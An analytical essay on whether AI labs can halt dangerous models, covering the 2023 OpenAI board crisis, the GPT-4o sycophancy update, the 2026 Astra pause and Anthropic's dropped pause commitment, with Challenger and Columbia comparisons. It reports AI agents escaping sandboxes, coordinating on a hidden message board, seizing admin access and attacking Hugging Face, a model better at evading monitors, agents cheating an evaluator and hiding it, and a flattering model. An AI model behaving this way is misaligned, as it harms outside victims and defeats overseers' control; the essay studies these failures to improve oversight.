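On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The nonprofit governed all of OpenAI's activities, including the business in which Microsoft had invested. Four of the board's six members made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two members were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who lost his board seat. The independent directors held no shares in OpenAI, and no investor had a vote.

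In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the board to do its job. The directors gave few details at the time. More came out in 2026, when Elon Musk, another co-founder, took OpenAI to trial for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission.

Toner testified that there was no single cause and described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite.

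Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says he was waiting until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. At the request of the three independent directors, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it to them in a disappearing email and did not tell Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

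One allegation, made by Musk's lawyer, was that Altman had released a model called GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Sutskever's memo mentioned the same episode, based on information from Murati, but he conceded under questioning that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury ruled against Musk on May 18, 2026. Musk's claims were about OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the verdict did not settle whether the directors had good reason to dismiss Altman.

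### How employees and Microsoft reversed the decision

Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, but Gioino recounts that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. In January 2023, a memo to Microsoft's board had projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, according to GeekWire. Nobody had warned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, of Altman's dismissal, and he called its handling "amateur city" in testimony reported in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He feared that staff would leave in large numbers, and that Altman and Brockman would start their own company or join Google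 or Musk. Microsoft soon announced that it had hired both men to lead a new AI department, and prepared to take in other OpenAI staff.

That offer made the employees' threat much more believable. Someone who resigns in protest usually gives up a salary and the company of her colleagues, but OpenAI's staff could expect to move together and keep working under the same leader. To keep Altman out, the directors had to risk losing almost everyone who worked for him.

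OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought she was clearly wrong in this case. The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI, but the talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Sutskever then signed a letter calling for Altman's return, to keep the company from being destroyed.

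OpenAI reinstated Altman four days after dismissing him. Three of the four directors who had voted against him resigned, and D'Angelo stayed. Altman and other insiders consulted Nadella about new directors. Nadella objected to two candidates with ties to Microsoft's competitors and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored him.

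### Three readings of the crisis

Some people see a safety check that failed. McCauley testified that directors were losing confidence in their oversight of the business just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, argued that a board could not tolerate a chief executive who skipped a safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe.

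The law firm WilmerHale reached a different conclusion after dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents. In the summary that OpenAI published, the firm attributed Altman's dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. A committee of the new board had hired the firm, and that board had an interest in showing that OpenAI was right to take Altman back. But the firm's finding is compatible with the directors' testimony. The directors acted because they believed they could no longer rely on the information they would need to recognise a dangerous product, not because they were trying to stop one.

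Others see a personnel dispute that the board handled badly. WilmerHale found that the directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, though his conduct did not oblige them to. They acted quickly and did not conduct a full inquiry, warn important partners or let Altman respond. Sutskever agreed that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo relied heavily on Murati, and he said it "didn't occur to" him to speak to several of the people the memo named as witnesses.

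If this reading is right, a better-prepared board might have won, because employees might have been less united against a decision that came with evidence and a public explanation. But a longer inquiry would also have given Altman time to rally support, which Sutskever feared.

The third reading is that staff and investors held the real authority all along. Fried and Reiter instead emphasize guardians who defeat their own mission. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates gain real authority by knowing more than their superior, whereas OpenAI's employees gained it by being able to leave. Their departure would also have defeated any attempt to stop the research. "It all just doesn't disappear," Nadella said in court, and the employees could have resumed the work at Microsoft.

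The outcome supports this third reading, but only for the most drastic power a board has. Replacing a popular chief executive is a much larger step than delaying a model, and employees who would resign over the replacement might accept a delay. The crisis may still have weakened smaller powers. A committee that orders a delay relies on the board to discipline an executive who ignores the order, and OpenAI's board had tried to remove its chief executive and failed.

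### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI's managers released an update to the GPT-4o model even though some of the company's expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that its behavioural tests had generally looked good. Its A/B tests, which give a new version to some users and compare their reactions with everyone else's, had also suggested that people liked the update.

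OpenAI had no test designed to detect sycophancy before a release. It released the update on April 25 and withdrew it three days later, according to FXStreet (2025), which quotes the company's admission that "this was the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers' impressions, which he calls "vibe checks" (Willison, 2025).

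OpenAI gave the positive test results, not the cost of waiting, as its reason for releasing the update, so the decision does not clearly show money overriding caution. The testers' objection was also vague, and was more about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy. A manager who held back every update that felt slightly off would release very few.

Commercial interests may have influenced the decision through the evidence it relied on. An A/B test measures what users like, which is close to what earns the company money. Many users enjoy flattery, so the test was more likely to hide this fault than to expose it. OpenAI could also undo its mistake cheaply, because it controlled the model and could restore the earlier version. Its quick reversal is therefore weak evidence about whether it would withdraw a product that had no substitute.

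### Delays that nobody resisted

The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit has the power to halt a release, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had used its authority. Not For Private Gain quotes the trial transcript, in which he recalled two occasions when "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee asked for more information before its final review, and this also delayed the model. He reported no pushback from the company.

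Kolter was under oath and in a position to know, though as the committee's chair he also had reason to present the committee as effective. His account suggests that most of its influence comes from questions rather than formal requests. When the committee asks about missing data, a company that wants approval by a deadline has to find the data before then, even if no one mentions a veto.

The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or at what cost. Delaying an unannounced product by a week might cost OpenAI very little. The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret, because managers may have accepted the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for delays they were willing to grant. A delay that the chief executive opposed but obeyed would be much stronger evidence of the committee's authority.

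### The Astra pause

OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 is the best-documented case of a laboratory holding back work it wanted to do. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety.

The slowdown began after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI first stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let each type of work resume once that work was safe enough. After the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, OpenAI continued smaller training runs under stricter controls, and work on products continued.

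The largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. On September 3, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after announcing that it might have Critical cyber capabilities.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Forlini cites outside estimates of $4 million to $15 million, but these cover only the computing used to investigate the attack. The commercial risk was probably larger, since OpenAI was preparing to list its shares and its competitor Anthropic was not pausing.

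The restart followed some evidence of improvement. OpenAI simulated the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, including tempting targets that models were not supposed to touch. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after those targets in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for Sol.

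However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning, and it sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors. Monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI had strengthened before restarting the work. The company released Astra anyway, noting that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide.

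OpenAI had no detailed standard for deciding when to resume work. Its *Preparedness Framework* was supposed to set out safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI classified Astra as Critical without having updated the framework, so it was working out the safeguards as it needed them. The company restarted work after meeting new conditions, as the first view predicts, but it wrote the conditions itself and judged whether it had met them.

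Employees may have pushed for restraint this time. Several leaders of OpenAI's safety work had recently left the company, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left without a pause. In 2023 employees had defeated the board by threatening to resign, and in 2026 a similar threat may have made slowing down less damaging to the company than carrying on. The effect of staff influence depends on what staff want, which is not always growth.

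Toner, who lost her board seat after the 2023 dismissal, welcomed the pause. She argued that laboratories should aim to take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however many weeks that requires. Freedman expected the length of such pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's behaviour. Both could shorten a pause, since a company under pressure may accept weaker evidence when strong evidence is hard to get.

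The Astra case shows that managers will sometimes choose to bear a substantial cost, but not what would have happened if they had wanted to continue and someone else had told them to stop.

### Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. The new policy's reason, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), is that a pause by one developer while others carried on without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe".

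Invented figures show what this argument needs. Suppose Anthropic's next model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a less careful competitor's has a 12% chance, and the two risks are independent. If both companies go ahead, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (0.90 × 0.88) = 20.8%.

If Anthropic pauses and the competitor does nothing differently, the chance falls to 12%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the competitor's risk above 20.8%, for instance if the competitor wins Anthropic's customers and spends the revenue on building more dangerous models faster. That might happen after a long pause but is unlikely after a two-week pause.

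Anthropic could reply that the calculation covers only one model. A laboratory that falls behind the frontier may also lose influence over regulation and the ability to study the most dangerous systems. Those losses could matter more than the risk from a single release, but they are harder to measure, and a company that wants to continue has a strong incentive to overestimate them.

Sharma explains that Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument the company used to justify dropping its promise. This is more approval than any other argument needs, and it makes it harder for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to use the argument on their own authority. But requiring more approvals doesn't protect in the same way as a rule for when to stop, because all the approvers may agree to continue.

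Critics think Anthropic gave up its most important commitment when it became inconvenient. In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers gave the dropped commitment as one of their reasons. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so probably not all of them wanted Anthropic to pause.

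The timing is consistent with the prediction that companies rewrite their rules before those rules constrain them, but also with a sincere change of mind about whether pausing alone does any good. To tell which explanation is right, outsiders would need to know whether any of Anthropic's models in 2026 would have triggered the old commitment, which would depend largely on Anthropic's own judgement of its safeguards.

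That August, four days before OpenAI described its wider slowdown, Anthropic published a report in which it said that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the report's safeguards. OpenAI, which still had a written duty to stop, had slowed down, while Anthropic had dropped its promise and had not slowed down. This may suggest that a written duty makes a company more likely to act, but OpenAI had also just suffered the more serious incident, and Anthropic's safeguards may have been better.

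Anthropic says it has held back at least once, by delaying the pretraining of a recent model for security reasons. A long delay at that stage could leave much expensive computing capacity idle or force the company to find another use for it. As Mills reports it, the company did not name the model or say when the delay happened or how long it lasted. The remark is some evidence that Anthropic will accept a delay for safety, but it does not show how expensive that delay could be.

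### What a list of stops leaves out

Most of these cases became public because a company chose to describe them, or because a court made someone testify. Without Musk's lawsuit, outsiders might never have heard of the two delays that Kolter's committee requested. The tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed", because the law requires companies to publish so little.

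The cases missing from the public record could support either view, and nobody outside the laboratories can say how the full record would compare. A laboratory may keep a successful stop quiet to avoid alarming investors or revealing its plans to competitors. It may also not disclose a request to stop that managers refused. Laboratories sometimes have reason to publicise restraint, too, particularly when regulators are watching.

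Even a complete count of stops would not measure safety. Suppose two laboratories each propose 20 releases. At the first, six of the models are dangerous, and a committee stops two of those six. At the second, engineers repair most faults early, so only one model is dangerous, and the committee stops none. The first laboratory stops more models, but it still releases four dangerous ones, while the second releases one.

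No public case shows anyone inside a laboratory imposing an expensive stop on managers who opposed it and making it last. The 2023 board came closest, but its dispute was over a person rather than a model, and it lost within four days. The US government had more success in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew two of its best models after an export-control order. These few cases suggest that formal power holds up better when the people who use it do not depend on the company's staff and investors.

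Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose when and how its safety committee has required safeguards, halted releases or delayed them. This disclosure would be more useful if it also included the requests that managers refused or talked the committee out of. Otherwise, a committee that asked for two delays and got both could report the same number of delays as one that asked for ten and got two.

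## Whether warnings reach someone who can act in time

A committee can delay a dangerous model only if it learns of the danger before the model is released. In the hospital example, the clinical director could suspend the triage model, but the drift barely showed in the monthly summary she read. Stop authority prevents harm only if, before the harm occurs, someone notices the fault and recognises what it means, the news reaches a person who can halt the system, that person decides to halt it, and others carry out the decision.

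Several of these steps failed at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The detailed timeline the company published that August shows much of what its staff knew from week to week, but often not who made the decisions.

### From the first signs to the restart

OpenAI was training and testing AI agents in sandboxes, many of which were meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, as well as some forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not disclosed which team this was, whom the team told, or whether the team could have paused the training itself.

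On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a test of hacking ability and found that agents were using an internal service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. OpenAI has not explained the staff's reasoning or identified who could have overruled them. The responders may have seen the activity as a side effect of the test, since asking models to hack may set off security alarms even when the test is going to plan.

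The agents had gained administrator access to the internal service the day before. They kept it until July 4, when their heavy use crashed the service. After an alert on July 5, responders discovered the intrusion, took the service offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials and began closing the security holes they knew about. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time and did not see the significance of agents communicating with one another. But on-call staff had found the board eight days before the July 5 alert. The leaders dealt with a compromised server, while the findings from May and June pointed to a wider problem: the models kept looking for ways out. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart.

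### How OpenAI recognised its own models

The agents were back on the internet by July 8, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Not For Private Gain says around 700 agents took part. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

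Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that a further security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to files in which the agents had stored Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and heard that it had already done so. On July 20, about eight weeks after its staff had seen the first signs, OpenAI realized that it was responsible for the attack. It disclosed this publicly on July 21.

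Carrying out the halt took longer still. OpenAI blocked the hacking test on July 20 and reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work with that family of research models. On July 29 it shut down another version it had since found. The company is now building tools to halt every test of a given type at once.

### Missed warnings and warnings that nobody acted on

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. More monitoring can reduce missed signs. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors with hindsight, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar fault.

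The responders already had an alert on June 27, so an alert alone would not have been enough. Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers two weeks later, on July 11. Even three levels of review, at 24 hours each, would have finished with 11 days to spare. Once the break-in began, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. At that stage, only staff on duty or an automatic shutdown could have acted fast enough.

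Under a new OpenAI rule, staff should pause work if they cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. This would help in such an emergency, but the rule covers alerts from the monitoring system, and the warning in May came from employees. The company is therefore writing rules on which events staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which had happened by late May. It will also specify who can pause work and who can approve a restart, which suggests that this was unclear in July.

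### What the safety committee was told

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release and may also have a say over tests. Fortune (2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson on July 24 as saying the committee was overseeing the company's review of the attack. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee heard anything before July 20. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to publish how it kept the committee informed and what the committee did in response.

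If the committee knew nothing until July 20, it could not have used its powers to prevent the attack, and warnings need a faster route to it. If it knew of the earlier break-outs and let the tests resume, its part-time members need better judgement or more technical help.

A frontier laboratory produces too many anomalies for the committee to usefully hear about each one, but the committee could ask to be told within a day about any confirmed case of a model reaching the internet without permission. Under that rule, it would have heard about the matter in May. OpenAI has not said whether any of its new escalation rules will lead to a report to the committee.

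### Two explanations of the attack

In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, created by the UN General Assembly, published a brief on the incident. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* emphasises that no human directed the agents' individual steps, and that more capable agents may be better at concealing what they do. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), warns that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of AI agents.

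Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. The chronology gives them considerable support. People at OpenAI saw agents breaking the rules in May and June, advised that a test did not need to stop, and resumed testing after a crash. But the panel did not ignore this, since its press release describes overlooked cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson.

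If the main problem was oversight, clearer rules on who must be told would help considerably in future. But the panel also found that some agents had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. If agents get better at hiding what they do, staff may have no warning to pass on, and a laboratory would need to limit what its agents can do even when nothing looks wrong.

The panel adds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. When OpenAI investigated, for example, it confirmed its role only by comparing information with Hugging Face.

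### Evidence that nobody had read

A laboratory may hold evidence of a fault that no one has read. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the company found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

Anthropic already had the evidence in its records but apparently did not recognise it until another laboratory's accident prompted it to look. Until then, managers who could have halted those tests had no warning to act on. A laboratory could instead search its transcripts on a fixed schedule and report any confirmed break-out to someone who can stop the tests.

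### The Challenger launch

In 1986, engineers warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger, but their warning did not reach the NASA officials who made the final decision. On the evening of January 27, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. The company recommended waiting until the temperature reached at least 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was for freezing weather.

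Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers asked to confer privately, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They then reversed the recommendation, although the engineers still objected. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the US president, found that the senior NASA officials who approved the launch did not know about Thiokol's original recommendation or the engineers' continued opposition. The commission concluded that the officials were highly unlikely to have approved the launch if they had known all the facts.

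A hypothetical example shows why long chains of command are unreliable in this way. If a warning passes through four people, each with an 80% chance of passing it on intact, it reaches the top with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. With two people, the probability is 64%. Adding a second, independent chain of four raises it to about the same level, 1 − (1 − 0.41)² ≈ 65%. A second chain helps only if someone starts a warning, so it would not have helped on June 27 if the responders saw nothing worth reporting.

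The engineers also presented their evidence in a way that made it hard to interpret. The discussion that evening focused on the flights on which seals had been damaged, and these had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The commission looked at all 24 earlier flights. Seals had been damaged on all four of the coldest and on only three of the other 20. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage is

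35/10,626 ≈ 0.3%.

Managers who saw that comparison would have found it harder to call the evidence inconclusive. An AI evaluator who reports only the tests that went wrong can weaken her own warning in the same way.

### Normalisation of deviance

Thiokol had already briefed senior officials at NASA headquarters about the seals in August 1985, and the commission judged that briefing detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. Getting a warning to senior officials is therefore not enough if they have come to regard the fault as normal.

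The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the "normalisation of deviance". In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argues that the managers did not knowingly gamble with the astronauts' lives or break NASA's rules. Engineers first found damage to a seal after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any such damage, but the engineers analysed it, concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety, and formally accepted the risk. When later flights came back with more damage, they widened the range they considered acceptable, and each safe return seemed to confirm the previous decision.

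Safe returns were weaker evidence than they seemed. If each flight had a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be

0.9²⁴ ≈ 8%.

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes an employee saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The June 27 advice also fits the pattern, because staff saw agents doing something they were not supposed to and let it continue. The July 7 restart fits less well, because NASA's managers had discussed the damaged seals for years and accepted them, whereas OpenAI's response leaders apparently did not know about the message board.

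Vaughan's account also suggests a weakness in the decision records that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. NASA had extensive paperwork on the seals, with signatures at every level. A record that refers only to the previous decision can make a growing fault look like a settled question. To avoid this, each record could compare the fault with what the designers originally expected.

### An independent authority after Columbia

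NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in February 2003. Insulating foam had struck its wing during launch, and engineers asked for images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. Managers did not pursue the requests, partly because foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster. Columbia broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that managers had again made engineers prove that the situation was unsafe, when they should have required proof that it was safe.

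The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It alone would be able to grant exceptions to technical requirements. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, so managers of a delayed flight could not redefine a fault as normal.

NASA set up such an authority under its chief engineer, then reorganised it within about two years, giving much of its power to the engineering departments of the agency's field centres. This kept the authority close to people who knew the hardware, but also placed it among colleagues who depended on the same projects. Specialists can still take a disagreement up the hierarchy as far as NASA's administrator.

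By 2006, the changes had helped safety objections reach someone who could stop a launch. That year, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had dealt with another foam hazard. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and decided to launch anyway, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two officials accepted his decision, and Discovery returned safely.

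Unlike the officials who approved the Challenger launch, Griffin knew who objected and why, and others could ask him to defend his choice. But the objectors did not have the final say, and a safe landing does not prove they were wrong. An AI laboratory that copied this arrangement would get warnings to its chief executive more reliably, but she could still overrule them.

### Time to build and time to check

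Even a well-informed official needs time to assess a warning before the next model arrives. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want laboratories to publish two figures for each new generation of model. The first, time to build, runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, time to check, is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents are fixed in advance. The review would cover what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it to do, and what remains unexplained.

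Neither figure has a natural limit. A review can take longer than training without anything being wrong, particularly if several teams work in parallel. The concern is review debt, Rosenbacke and colleagues' term for what builds up when a laboratory moves on to the next model before resolving important questions about the last.

They therefore propose a rule, published in advance, on what the laboratory must finish before its next major step. The choice of step matters a lot. Suppose a laboratory takes three months to build a model, and its only review team takes four months to check one.

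| What the rule requires | Time between releases | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 months | One more released model each year |
| A finished review before each release | 4 months | Models waiting for review, which staff may already be using |
| A finished review before training the next model | 7 months | Only what the review did not cover |

A second review team would bring the time between releases in the middle row back to three months. The last row would not change unless the two teams could split a single review. Because the strictest rule more than doubles the time between releases, Rosenbacke and colleagues would make such a rule binding only through their proposed contract between laboratories.

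The same approach could apply to smaller steps. OpenAI could have barred hacking tests from resuming until reviewers had explained how agents got onto the internet and why they were communicating. It could not have met that condition on July 7. Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest recording the time between a significant warning and an adequate assessment of it, which in this case was about two months.

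### How a laboratory could game the figures

Rosenbacke and colleagues expect laboratories to manipulate these measures as soon as anything depends on them. A laboratory that wanted to look well checked could count months of early experiments as building time, so that the review seemed short by comparison. A laboratory that had to finish a review before training its next model could do the opposite: start the real training, call it an experiment and begin the official count later. Recording the time for each stage separately would make both kinds of manipulation easier to spot.

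Time to check is even easier to manipulate. A laboratory could choose a narrow review, rush the reviewers, or describe a new model as an update that needs no review of its own. A fast review may also be more careful than a slow one, so neither figure measures safety.

Under the proposed remedy, an outside supervisor would keep both clocks, hold the original logs, audit a sample of decisions, and publish any change in the counting rules. The supervisor, not the laboratory, would define a complete review. This resembles medical trials, in which researchers state what will count as success before they see the results. Until such a supervisor exists, laboratories would have to keep their own clocks and publish their definitions.

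Under the rule, someone would still have to decide whether an explanation is good enough, and managers who want to restart may accept one that covers only the faults they already know about. On July 7, OpenAI had closed the known security holes, but its agents found new ones within a day.
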